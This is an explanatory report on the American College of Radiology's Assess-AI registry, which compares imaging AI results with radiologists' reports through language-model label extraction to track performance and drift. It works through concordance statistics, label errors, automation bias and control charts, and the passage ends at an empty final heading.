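# Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for monitoring imaging AI in use

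## What Assess-AI is and what data it collects

Assess-AI is a registry that collects data on how imaging AI performs once hospitals and radiology practices are using it. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional association of US radiologists and related specialists, launched it in November 2024 and runs it. Participating sites send in their AI products' results and the radiologists' reports on the same exams. In return, they see how often the two agree and how their agreement rate compares with the national rate.

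Suppose a patient has a head CT in an emergency department after a fall. An AI product analyzes the images and flags a possible intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), but the radiologist who reads the scan reports no bleeding. Software at the hospital removes identifying details and sends the AI result and the report text to the ACR, where a large language model extracts the radiologist's finding as "positive" or "negative". The registry compares the two results and records a disagreement. This happens after the radiologist has signed the report, so it doesn't affect that patient's care. It also doesn't establish whether the patient was bleeding. The intended value comes from thousands of such comparisons, which give a site a concordance rate (the share of exams where the AI and the report agree) that it can track over months.

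### Why a cleared product needs watching

Most imaging AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The product must have the same intended use as that device, and either the same technology or differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). The FDA bases its decision on information the manufacturer submits.

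The FDA authorized 1,430 AI devices between September 1995 and December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of these, 1,376 went through 510(k) and 1,094 were radiology devices. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by its September 4, 2026 update. IntuitionLabs counted 181 entries with decision dates in 2026, including 135 in radiology. Adding those 135 to the earlier count would give about 1,230 radiology devices. The actual number may be higher, because the FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that it is not comprehensive.

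FDA clearance does not establish how well a product will work on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. Bibb Allen, then chief medical officer of the ACR's Data Science Institute, gave the example of his own hospital in Alabama in Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*. Its patients have very high rates of obesity and metabolic disease, and Allen saw no reason to assume that a vendor's test results would apply to them. Hospitals also replace scanners and alter protocols after they install a product, as Christoph Wald, then chair of the ACR's informatics commission, pointed out in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*. The product itself can change too. About a tenth of the AI devices cleared in 2025 came with a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, that allows certain updates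 without a new submission.

Differences in prevalence, the share of examined patients who have a condition, can matter a lot even when the product works exactly as it did in testing. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the AI flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the AI clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

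A hemorrhage detector might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96% (illustrative figures). The manufacturer tests it on 1,000 scans, 300 of which show bleeding. It flags 270 of the scans with bleeding and 28 of the 700 normal scans, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about 91%. A hospital then runs it on 1,000 scans, only 50 of which show bleeding. It flags 45 true cases and 38 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to 54%. Nearly half of its alerts there are wrong, even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. According to *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), prevalence is often higher in the data behind an FDA clearance than at the site that buys the product.

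Sites can also differ in how closely humans and AI agree. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes a test at two trusts (hospital groups) of Britain's National Health Service. Researchers simulated deployment by running two commercial chest X-ray products on past images from adult patients, and measured agreement between humans and AI at ten points over three months. The AI's outputs stayed stable for most findings. Agreement held steady at one trust and rose over time at the other. The evidence is modest because the deployment was simulated and agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. But it suggests that one hospital's figures are a poor guide to another's, and that agreement can change while the AI's output barely does.

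Coombs and colleagues state that published studies show performance varies across sites and patient subgroups. They conclude that hospitals remain responsible for checking products in their own settings. Coombs leads the ACR's Data Science Institute and Nierengarten works there, so they are not neutral about the remedy, but the arithmetic of prevalence holds regardless of their affiliation.

### The ACR and its registries

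The ACR has more than 40,000 members, according to its letter to the FDA about monitoring AI devices (American College of Radiology, 2025). They are physicians in diagnostic and interventional radiology, radiation oncology and nuclear medicine, along with medical physicists. The college writes practice standards and accredits facilities for CT, MRI, mammography and other kinds of imaging. On December 1, 2026, it extended accreditation to AI with a program that will begin at ten pilot sites in early 2027 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026).

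The ACR does most of its AI work through the Data Science Institute, which it founded in 2017. The institute publishes Define-AI, a collection of use cases that define clinical tasks for developers. A use case is one finding or measurement that an AI product addresses, such as hemorrhage on head CT. The institute also maintains AI Central, an online catalog of cleared products, and runs ARCH-AI, a recognition program for facilities that attest to good practice in governing AI.

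Assess-AI is part of the National Radiology Data Registry (NRDR), the ACR's group of quality registries. Older NRDR registries include the Dose Index Registry, the National Mammography Database and the Lung Cancer Screening Registry. Thousands of imaging facilities already send data to at least one NRDR registry and compare their figures with national ones. Assess-AI applies the same approach to AI products, and it can reuse the contracts and much of the software these facilities already have.

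### From plan to launch

The name Assess-AI was in use several years before the registry launched. Allen's undated interview with Health Imaging probably dates from about 2021, because it puts the number of FDA-cleared algorithms at a little over 340, and the FDA's list had nearly 350 that year. The article says the ACR "has established" the Assess-AI registry, alongside AI-Lab, a tool that lets a site test a product on its own cases. Allen's description of the registry's purpose still applies today. A hospital might track an AI detector for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) separately on each portable X-ray unit, notice that it has become worse on one of them, and trace the problem to a software upgrade on that unit.

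A working registry probably did not exist before November 2024. The *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024), the technical document for submitting data, was first issued in a version dated July 1, 2024, and eight revisions followed by October 16. Even the October version lists several ways of sending data as unsupported or in development, and its appendix of compatible systems contains only placeholders such as "Vendor A". Before November, the ACR clearly had a name and a purpose for the registry, the Define-AI use cases, the software for moving data (in existence since at least 2022) and, in the last few months, a detailed design for the feed. Some sites may have been testing connections that summer, which would explain the pace of the revisions.

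The design may also have changed during development. The American College of Radiology's *About Assess-AI*, a page on the NRDR portal, refers to information on an algorithm's effectiveness "reported by radiologists at the point of care". That phrase would suit a system in which radiologists mark each AI result as right or wrong while they read. The registry that launched gets this information from the written report instead, so radiologists have no extra work. NESTcc's *Lung-RADS Assist* describes a possible smaller forerunner, a project to evaluate one lung-cancer-screening algorithm with existing ACR technology, both before and after it reached the market.

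The American College of Radiology (2024) announced the launch of Assess-AI on November 18, 2024, calling it the world's first AI quality registry. The College promised performance reports to clinical sites and to AI developers, who could use them to improve later versions.

### What a site sends

Everything at the hospital's end runs through ACR Connect, software that a facility installs on its own server or in a private cloud. It links to the systems that already hold the data, such as the image archive, the reporting system and the AI platform. ACR Connect is the successor to TRIAD, an older ACR tool. In December 2025, 2,321 facilities were using ACR Connect, but that number covers all the ACR programs that rely on the software, not just Assess-AI.

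For the head CT, the registry must receive the AI result, the radiologist's report and the exam metadata, a technical description of how the scanner produced the images. The data dictionary in Bialecki's specification defines what each must contain.

| Item | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| AI result | Patient ID, exam number, study date, type of output, result, manufacturer, model, software version, date of analysis | Age, sex, race, ethnicity, exam name, scan type, body part, use of contrast |
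| Radiology report | Patient ID, exam number, study date, report text | Radiologist's ID, and the same patient and exam details |
| Exam metadata | Patient ID, exam number, study date | Scanner manufacturer, model, serial number and software version; scan settings such as slice thickness; age, sex, ethnicity |

A product may produce several outputs for one exam. A pneumothorax detector, for instance, can report presence, side and size, and each becomes a separate row. The ACR prefers that vendors encode results with common data elements, a shared set of codes, so that "present" from one company and "positive" from another are recorded as the same value.

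The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* list patient demographics as one of four categories of data that sites submit, but every demographic field in the data dictionary is optional. Age and sex are usually in the header of the image file and can be transferred automatically. The specification has no such route for race, which reaches the registry only if the site or the vendor supplies it with the AI result or the report. The ACR told the FDA that monitoring should cover error rates in demographic subgroups. How far Assess-AI can do this depends on how many sites fill in the optional fields. Scanner details are also optional, though a hospital would want them when looking for the cause of a drop in performance.

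ACR Connect checks the items before anything leaves the site. It looks for the required fields and the right format, and it accepts only final reports, so a trainee's preliminary overnight reading does not count. The ACR asks sites to submit data on all eligible patients, though they may leave out international ones. This matters because a site that sent only its easier exams would get a misleadingly good rate. According to the *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025), a study is complete once all three items have arrived. A site can look up which of its studies are missing an item.

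### De-identification and privacy

The registry collects exam metadata but not the images themselves. The preferred way to get the metadata is to send the full image files to the Assess-AI app inside the hospital. The app waits until ten minutes have passed without a new image, then extracts the metadata. Only metadata that does not identify the patient goes on to the American College of Radiology (ACR), as the ACR told the FDA. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* says the registry collects "DICOM image data" (DICOM is the standard format for medical images), which is imprecise.

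ACR Connect replaces the patient's ID, the exam number and the radiologist's ID with substitute codes. Only the submitting site can reverse the substitution, so the hospital can find the original scan behind a puzzling disagreement but the ACR cannot. Report text is harder to clean because a name can appear anywhere in a dictated paragraph. The app removes the identifying details it detects, and the site can preview the data before sending it. The site remains legally responsible for de-identifying the data correctly.

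The study date is the only protected health information (the US legal term for health data that could identify someone) that the registry requires. It needs the date to track the AI's performance over time. Once the report text reaches the American College of Radiology (ACR), commercial language models process it through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. According to the ACR, neither Amazon nor the companies behind the models may use the text.

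The record has no field for what happened to the patient afterwards. If a second scan the next morning showed a hemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologist had missed, the entry for the first scan would still count as agreement. The ACR said in December 2025 that it planned an optional link to hospitals' electronic health records, which could add more clinical data.

### Use cases

The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) names twelve use cases that the registry supports:

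- In the head and neck: intracranial hemorrhage, large vessel occlusion (a blocked major artery supplying the brain), brain mass effect (tissue pushed out of place), obstructive hydrocephalus (a blockage that makes fluid build up in the brain) and cervical spine fracture.
- In the chest and abdomen: pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), pneumothorax, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), tube malposition and pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen).
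- Breast density and bone age.

The list may not be exhaustive, since the ACR introduces it with "including". Stjepanovic's guide from April 2025 also mentions lung nodules on CT, which are missing from the 2026 list. Most of the twelve are yes-or-no questions, and many concern emergencies, where AI typically moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. But breast density is a category and bone age is an estimate in years and months, so for these two the registry needs a rule for how close the AI and the radiologist must be to count as agreeing.

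## Agreement between AI results and radiologists' reports

The concordance rate is the share of exams in which the AI result matches the surrogate label, counting only exams that have both. The surrogate label is the finding that a language model extracts from the radiologist's report. According to Stjepanovic's guide, the registry updates the rate monthly, and a site views it for one facility, one use case and one algorithm at a time.

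Accuracy is the share of exams in which the AI result matches the patient's actual condition. The concordance rate is guaranteed to equal accuracy only if every radiologist was right and the language model read every report correctly.

Suppose a hospital runs a hemorrhage detector on 1,000 head CTs in a month, and 100 of them show bleeding. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the bleeds and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 scans without bleeding and clears the other 855. If the reports and labels are all correct, the AI and the label agree on 90 + 855 = 945 exams, a concordance rate of 94.5%.

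Even with perfect labels, the agreement rate doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A second detector that raises no false alarms but misses 55 of the 100 bleeds would also score 94.5%, and one that never flagged anything would score 90%. Nine in ten scans are normal, so the rate mostly reflects how the AI performs on those, but a missed bleed usually matters more than a false alarm. The American College of Radiology told the FDA that users may tolerate fewer misses for critical findings, and it listed miss rates, sensitivity and predictive values as key measures alongside concordance. A site can download its individual cases from the dashboard, so it should be able to count misses and false alarms separately.

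### From report text to label

Some hospitals already make this comparison by hand. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that manual review of AI results against reports was fairly common because it is simple to do, although ten of the participants were not monitoring their AI at all. Assess-AI automates the slow part, which is reading the reports. The American College of Radiology describes the process roughly as follows:

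1. The ACR appends the de-identified report to a prompt written for the use case. Its example for head CT asks "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?" and requests a one-word answer, positive or negative.
2. It sends the text to a commercial language model through Amazon Bedrock, which offers about 20 models from Amazon and other companies.
3. The model returns its answer, and the registry stores it as the surrogate label.
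4. The registry compares the label with the AI result, which it has already converted from the vendor's own format into a standard one.

Until recently, developers had to train a separate language model for each use case, according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025), a review of how researchers label medical images. With a general-purpose model, adding a use case mostly means writing and testing a new prompt.

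Measured agreement depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt. The language model has to classify a report as positive or negative even if the radiologist wrote that a small bleed "cannot be excluded" or that a follow-up scan shows "no change". Definitions can also differ. If a detector is designed to find fresh bleeding and the prompt covers any hemorrhage, a scan with only old blood could count as a disagreement even though the AI, the radiologist and the language model were all correct. The ACR's published example prompt is short, and the prompts in use may well be more specific.

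In 2026 the ACR's Data Science Institute published the technical framework for Assess-AI in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. The ACR's summary of the article describes the same steps, from local de-identification through prompting to the investigation of discordant cases, but contains no figures on how often the extracted labels are correct. The ACR says it tests its prompts, chooses among models and monitors their performance, but a site also needs an error rate for each use case to judge how many of its disagreements come from the extraction step.

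### What extraction errors do to the figures

This example uses the same month of 1,000 head CTs and assumes that the radiologists are always right but the extractor is not. The extractor misses 3% of the positive reports and mislabels 1% of the negative ones, and its errors are independent of the AI's. "Apparent sensitivity" is the share of label-positive exams that the AI flagged, and "apparent specificity" is the share of label-negative exams that it cleared. The counts in the right-hand column include fractions because they are averages over many such months.

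| | Perfect extraction | With extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI positive, label positive | 90 | 87.75 |
| AI negative, label positive | 10 | 18.25 |
| AI positive, label negative | 45 | 47.25 |
| AI negative, label negative | 855 | 846.75 |
| Concordance rate | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| Apparent specificity | 95.0% | 94.7% |

The concordance rate falls by only about one percentage point, but apparent sensitivity falls by seven. Most of the drop in sensitivity comes from the 1% error on negative reports. The extractor wrongly labels nine of the 900 negative reports as positive. The AI correctly cleared nearly all nine, and each one it cleared now counts as a missed bleed. These false misses have a large effect on sensitivity because there are only 100 real bleeds.

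Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, using simulated datasets of 10,000 cases. They began with a perfect AI model and a condition present in 10% of patients. When the extractor wrongly labeled 10% of the negative cases as positive, the model's apparent sensitivity fell to about 53%, because the AI flagged only the 1,000 true cases among the 1,900 labeled positive. (The abstract attributes this figure to a 5% error rate, but the results section and the arithmetic both support 10%.) The concordance rate in the same scenario would still be 91%. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that prompts for rare findings should prioritize avoiding false positives. Most of the registry's use cases probably involve rare findings.

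The assumption that the AI's errors and the extractor's errors are independent is doubtful. A subtle or postoperative scan may cause the AI to err and also lead the radiologist to write a hedged sentence that the extractor misclassifies. Label errors can therefore make a product look better or worse than it is. In the worked example, if all 12 of the extractor's mistakes fell on exams that the AI also got wrong, the concordance rate would rise to 95.7% and apparent sensitivity to 93%, above the true sensitivity of 90%.

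Comparing a site's rate with the national rate partly solves this problem. If the extractor makes the same mistakes everywhere, every site's rate shifts by a similar amount, and the difference between a site's rate and the national rate is still meaningful. But the ACR notes that reports differ greatly between institutions and between radiologists. A hospital whose radiologists hedge more than most could have a low rate for that reason alone.

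### Tests on real hemorrhage reports

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of the registry's method. The study covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices, performed between December 2023 and May 2024. Aidoc's commercial detector had flagged 13,569 of them, about 4%. ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the finding from each report, and radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen cases to establish the ground truth.

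The extraction was almost perfect. All of ChatGPT's "positive" answers were correct, as were 98.8% of its "negative" ones. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study on the HealthManagement website, notes that the team had refined the prompt on more than 1,000 reports. It adds that ChatGPT read only the "Impression", the short conclusion at the end of a report, and made its single error by missing a bleed that the radiologist had described elsewhere in the text. Assess-AI submits the full report text, which should prevent that mistake, though a longer text also gives the model more chances to pick up a mention of an old or suspected bleed.

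Using this kind of monitoring, Rohren and colleagues also found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE ones, and nearly four times as high when the images contained artifacts. The sample was small, so these estimates could be far off, but a hospital would want to know about a difference anywhere near that size.

The AI had flagged all 200 reviewed cases, so the study provides no estimate of how many bleeds the AI missed. It also tested the extractor on far fewer negative reports than the headline number suggests. The extractor made one error among the reports it labeled negative, and its negative predictive value of 98.8% implies that the sample had about 82 truly negative reports. It made no mistakes on those 82, but that is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 3.6%. An error rate that high on negative reports would,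 on its own, cut the apparent sensitivity in the worked example from 90% to about 69%.

In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models on the impressions of 29,766 head CT reports from 14 hospitals that used Viz.ai's hemorrhage detector. They then scored the same detector output four times, each time against labels from a different model or combination of models. The detector's accuracy against the labels, which is the same as a concordance rate, was 94% or 95% every time. However, its apparent sensitivity was only 46% to 53%, and 59% to 74% of its flags matched the labels.

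The stable 94–95% is only slightly better than a detector that flagged nothing would have scored. The published figures imply that the labels marked roughly 6–8% of the scans as positive, so such a detector would have scored 92–94%. Some of the apparent misses behind the low sensitivity were presumably real and others were label errors, but the four scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

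Two radiologists also read 1,726 of the impressions, including every one where the AI and the combined label disagreed. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best language models matched the radiologists 78% to 79% of the time. The sample consisted mostly of disagreements, which are harder to classify than ordinary reports. The mismatches also arose partly because the prompt did not explicitly exclude bleeding in the scalp, so the models often counted scalp hematomas as intracranial.

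Differences in sampling probably explain much of the gap between the two studies, and Rohren's more thorough prompt development may explain some of the rest. Both teams used models that are now well out of date, and current models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a better model can't recover a finding that the radiologist left unclear. Assess-AI's own labels could be as good as Rohren's or noticeably worse, and this may vary by finding, for example between pneumothorax and tube malposition.

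### Whether the report can stand in for the truth

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that the radiologist is right. In its letter to the FDA, the ACR calls final reports the "primary clinical reference standard" for checking AI. Using them makes practical sense because a qualified physician has looked at every scan, the report already exists, and the patient's doctors act on it. No other source covers every exam at so little cost.

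In the Rohren study, radiologists missed seven bleeds that the AI had flagged, mostly on night shifts in emergency rooms. The AI also raised 71 false alarms, which the radiologists rejected. A registry that compared AI results with reports would record all 78 cases the same way, as a positive AI result against a negative report, even though the AI was right in about one in eleven of them.

A bigger problem is that the radiologist has often seen the AI result before writing the report. At the hospitals that Flanders and colleagues studied, every AI result was available during dictation. They list this as a limitation called "incorporation bias", because the AI result helped shape the report it was judged against. Rohren's team found one case of automation bias, in which a radiologist deferred to a false alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* treats rising agreement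 at one British trust as a possible sign of automation bias.

Measured agreement can rise because radiologists repeat the AI's errors. In the same 1,000 head CTs, with perfect extraction, the AI misses 10 bleeds and raises 45 false alarms. If the radiologists, reassured by a negative AI result, overlook 4 of those bleeds and also accept 5 of the false alarms, the concordance rate rises from 94.5% to 95.4% and apparent sensitivity rises from 90% to 94%. Yet four patients have an undetected hemorrhage, and five are wrongly diagnosed with one.

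The ACR told the FDA that the number of alerts and overnight use affect concordance, because of fatigue and automation bias. It also said that a product's accuracy depends partly on whether radiologists use it for triage, alongside their own reading or as a check afterwards. A product that runs only after the radiologist has finished the report cannot influence it, so its results would give a much better comparison. The ACR also acknowledged that radiologists cannot easily verify some quantitative outputs. If a radiologist copies such a measurement into the report, the report will agree with the AI even when the measurement is wrong.

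For some conditions, even a careful, independent reading can't show whether the AI is right. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt certain radiology AI from 510(k) review. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a product less safe or effective. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader, the AI and the "true" disease state agree until after a misdiagnosis. In screening mammography, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a true positive from a false one.

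The FDA's argument was about review before sale, and its mammography example applies only weakly to the current registry. Assess-AI covers breast density but does not list breast cancer detection among its use cases. A scan is usually enough to diagnose a sizable hemorrhage or a collapsed lung. The FDA's point would apply fully if the registry added cancer detection and still relied on the report alone.

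### What expert review can repair

The ACR calls its labels "surrogate ground truth" because a language model infers the findings and no radiologist annotates them. It warns that such models can hallucinate and be overconfident. It also told the FDA that automated determinations can be flawed and that experts must review discordant cases. Coombs and colleagues describe a reviewer at the hospital who examines the images, the report and the AI result, works out why the report and the AI result disagree, and can send feedback to the registry.

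A hospital could correct almost all of the effect of extraction errors on its results by reviewing every discordant case. In the table above, the version with extraction errors produces about 66 discordant cases a month. In about 11 of them, the AI was right and the extractor was wrong, which a reviewer can see by reading the report. The other 54 or so are real AI errors, out of 55 in the whole month. However, reviewing 66 cases a month for a single product is a fair amount of work.

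Reviewing discordant cases doesn't catch errors that the radiologist and the AI share, because those exams count as agreement and are never reviewed. In the example with automation bias, 4 of the 859 exams that both called negative show bleeds. To find them, someone would have to reread the images from a random sample of concordant exams without knowing the earlier results, and would read about 215 scans for each missed bleed. Rereading only the reports wouldn't help, since they contain the mistake.

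### AI that drafts the report

The problem of independence is worst for AI models that draft the report, which the radiologist then edits and signs. The ACR said in July 2026 that it was working on a scalable, automated way to assess these models and planned to add it to Assess-AI "in the very near future". The announcement did not describe the method.

Comparing the findings in an AI-drafted report with those in the signed report would measure how much radiologists change the draft, because the signed report is an edited copy of it. If the model omits a small pneumothorax and the radiologist doesn't notice, both texts omit it and the registry records agreement. A high concordance rate could therefore mean that the drafts are excellent, or that busy radiologists are signing them with little scrutiny.

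Models that draft reports could also affect the agreement figures for other products. When a model has drafted a head CT report, the surrogate label taken from that report for a separate hemorrhage detector partly reflects the drafting model's output. If the two products tend to miss the same kinds of bleed, they will agree with each other more than either agrees with an unaided radiologist.

A sounder comparison would need a radiologist's reading made without the AI draft, or later evidence such as a follow-up scan or an operation. The ACR is a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade models that draft reports, using embargoed data. However, the drafts they grade are for test cases rather than a hospital's own patients.

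## Detecting drift and tracing its cause

Misread reports and radiologists who defer to the AI make it hard to tell how accurate a product is, but they matter less for detecting a change. If the language model misreads the same share of reports every month and radiologists rely on the AI to the same degree, a fall in the concordance rate still means that something else has changed. Finding the cause is harder, because a new scanner, a new mix of patients, an AI update and a change in the radiologists' habits can all produce the same fall.

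### Four causes of the same dip

The images the AI receives change when a hospital buys a scanner, asks for thinner slices or installs new scanner software. The patients change when referral patterns shift or a health system buys another hospital, two examples the American College of Radiology gave the FDA. Vendors update their products. Radiologists change as temporary staff arrive or as regular staff gain or lose trust in the AI.

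The registry covers these causes unevenly. The table sorts the fields in Bialecki's 2024 specification by the change they could reveal.

| What changed | Required data | Optional data | No field for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner or protocol | None | Scanner model, serial number, software version, last calibration date, slice thickness, reconstruction settings | The images themselves |
| Patients | Report text, which gives the share with the condition | Age, sex, race, ethnicity | Inpatient, outpatient or emergency |
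| AI product | Manufacturer, model, software version, date of analysis | Not applicable | Locally adjusted settings |
| Radiologists | Report text | Radiologist's coded ID | Whether the radiologist opened, accepted or overrode the AI result |

A site that submits only the required fields can link a dip to an AI update but has no scanner data to check. The ACR told the FDA that monitoring needs the patient's location (inpatient, outpatient or emergency), but the specification has no field for it. The name of the scanning station, another optional field, might partly make up for this at a hospital with a dedicated emergency scanner.

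The shares of positive AI results and positive reports help narrow down the cause of drift. In the running example of 1,000 head CTs, the detector flags 135 scans and the radiologists report bleeding on 100. If the hospital became a trauma center and the number of bleeds rose to 300 per 1,000 scans, the detector would flag 305. The concordance rate would fall from 94.5% to 93.5% even though sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed. Both shares would rise, suggesting a change in patients. If the detector's flags fell to 115 while the positive reports stayed at 100, a change in the scanner or the AI version would be a more likely cause.

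In a letter to the FDA, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) says hospitals should first rule out causes outside the AI model. RSNA calls such causes "far more common" and gives two examples: a new scanner whose metadata confuses the software that prepares images for the AI, and temporary staff who use the product inappropriately. If the model is at fault, RSNA distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. For example, a hospital that began counting old blood as a positive finding would create concept drift even if its scans stayed the same.

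The ACR's own labeling could also cause a dip. If the ACR switched language models or rewrote a prompt, the labels would shift at every site at once. The national rate would move too, but a site that looked only at its own trend could mistake the change for drift.

### From the dashboard to the individual scan

The first step is to check that the data are complete. The accrual report, as Stjepanovic describes it, shows how many AI results, radiology reports and sets of exam metadata have arrived. It updates continuously and covers the last 14 days by default. A gap in any of these data may mean that a connection has failed, and the concordance rate for that period is then based on only some of the exams. Users with access to a whole organization's data can also find AI results that arrived with neither a radiology report nor metadata. The single-facility view doesn't show these, presumably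 because the app uses the image files to identify each scan's facility.

The monthly concordance dashboard plots the site's rate beside the national rate for the same use case and algorithm, with a line marking the 95% confidence interval of the national rate. According to the American College of Radiology, sites can also compare themselves with facilities of a similar region, type, trauma level and urban or rural setting.

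Coombs and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which new scanner software lowers one AI model's concordance rate. The hospital filters its results by scanner and software version and finds that the drop is associated with the new software. It then discusses possible adjustments with its imaging IT staff and the AI vendor, and they document what they do.

The scenario has no figures, so this illustration uses the running example. Suppose the 1,000 monthly head CTs and the 100 patients with bleeds are split evenly between two scanners, and an upgrade to one scanner cuts the detector's sensitivity there from 90% to 50%. Across the hospital, sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% and the concordance rate from 94.5% to 92.5%. Filtering by scanner shows a concordance rate of 90.5% for the upgraded scanner and 94.5% for the other. This four-point gap is easier to see than the two-point fall across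 the hospital, even though each scanner contributes only half the scans.

ACR's product page lists filters for scanner manufacturer, clinician, and patient demographics. The manufacturer filter wouldn't separate two scanners from the same company, but a hospital could download its cases and sort them by serial number if it had submitted that optional field.

The upgraded scanner accounts for 25 of the month's 30 missed bleeds, but someone still has to look at the scans to find out why. A reviewer at the hospital uses ACR Connect to recover the real exam numbers, then opens the cases in its Forensics app, the tool for examining discordant cases. The reviewer might find that the new software smooths the images enough to hide thin bleeds. Or the language model might have misread the reports, in which case the scanner didn't cause the apparent misses.

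The ACR's letter describes responding to a real fault by telling the vendor, auditing a targeted set of cases and, where patients are at risk, suspending the product or rolling it back. A further evaluation period comes before full use resumes.

There appears to be no published case of Assess-AI catching a real failure. Tessa Cook, who chairs the ACR's Commission on Informatics, writes that the registry's metrics guide sites when they update a model, take it offline or retire it, but she gives no example. The registry is only two years old and hospitals seldom publish their internal quality work, so it may well have caught some. For now, the argument that it can detect drift is based on its design and on what other monitoring programs have found.

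### How large a fall would stand out

The number of scans a site performs largely determines whether anyone notices a two-point fall. The table gives the 95% margin of error for one month, assuming correct labels and a known starting point.

| | Fall to detect | Margin at 1,000 scans | Margin at 200 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance rate | 2 points (94.5% to 92.5%) | ±1.4 points | ±3.2 points |
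| Sensitivity | 20 points (90% to 70%) | ±6 points | ±13 points |

Suppose each site raises an alarm when its concordance rate drops below the lower margin. In any one month, the site with 1,000 scans has about a 75% chance of catching the fall, and the site with 200 has about a 25% chance. Comparing a month only with the one before is even less likely to catch it, because both figures vary by chance. At 1,000 scans, the margin for the difference is about 2 points, as large as the fall.

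The interval on the dashboard describes the uncertainty in the national rate, so it doesn't solve this problem. If the ACR calculates it in the usual way, from 100,000 pooled exams, it would extend only 0.14 percentage points either side. The rate at a site with 200 scans would fall outside it in most months by chance alone. Small sites need to calculate a margin for their own volume.

Pooling five months at the smaller site gives 1,000 scans and narrows the margin to 1.4 points, but it slows detection. If the fall began in the fourth month, the pooled rate would be 93.7%, still within the margin.

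Tracking the positive cases separately helps more. At 200 scans a month, about 20 patients have bleeds, and the fall in sensitivity raises the expected number of misses from two to six. An alarm set at five or more misses would catch the fall in about three months out of four, roughly the larger site's chance of detecting it from its concordance rate. The alarm would also go off by mistake in about 4% of normal months. Label errors lower apparent sensitivity, as the earlier example showed, but they hardly obscure the fall if they stay constant. With the errors in that example, apparent sensitivity would drop from 83% to 64%.

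Sensitivity can even fall while concordance rises. AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* describes a study at Emory that used a language model to extract labels from 8,966 CT reports and check a pulmonary embolism detector against them. The detector's sensitivity was 93% in its FDA clearance documents and 80.3% in use, while its specificity rose from 93.7% to 98%. If 10% of the patients had an embolism (an assumed figure), the concordance rate would rise from 93.6% to 96.2%, and a site that watched only that overall rate would see an improvement. The study compared clearance data with hospital data, so it doesn't show drift over time, and label errors may explain part of the lower sensitivity.

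### Control charts

In its letter to the FDA, RSNA recommended statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that compares each new result with the normal variation around a historical mean. It described two triggers: a result several standard deviations from that mean, or several consecutive results on the same side of it. The second can catch a lasting shift that is too small to set off the first.

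RSNA didn't specify numbers. Three standard deviations is a common limit. At the site with 200 scans a month, a concordance chart with that limit would take 13 months on average to signal the fall, while a chart of missed bleeds with the same kind of limit would take two to three months. Textbooks often use eight consecutive points for the other trigger, which takes at least eight months with monthly data.

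A control chart compares a hospital with its own past, while the Assess-AI dashboard compares it with other hospitals. If a vendor sent a flawed update to every customer, all their rates would drop together and each site would still look normal against the national figure, but a control chart would show the drop. If a product had performed poorly at one hospital from the first day, the chart would be steady, and only the comparison with other sites would reveal the problem.

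The registry requires the AI's software version, so when an update reaches hospitals at different times, the ACR could also compare sites on the old version with sites on the new one during the same month. No single hospital can do this. The published descriptions of the dashboards don't mention such a comparison.

RSNA also advised hospitals to recalculate the baseline after a scanner upgrade or a change in how widely they use a product. But a hospital that reset its baseline to 92.5% before investigating the decline would then treat the worse performance as normal. Coombs and colleagues tell administrators at Assess-AI sites to set their own thresholds for case review.

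### What other monitoring programs have found

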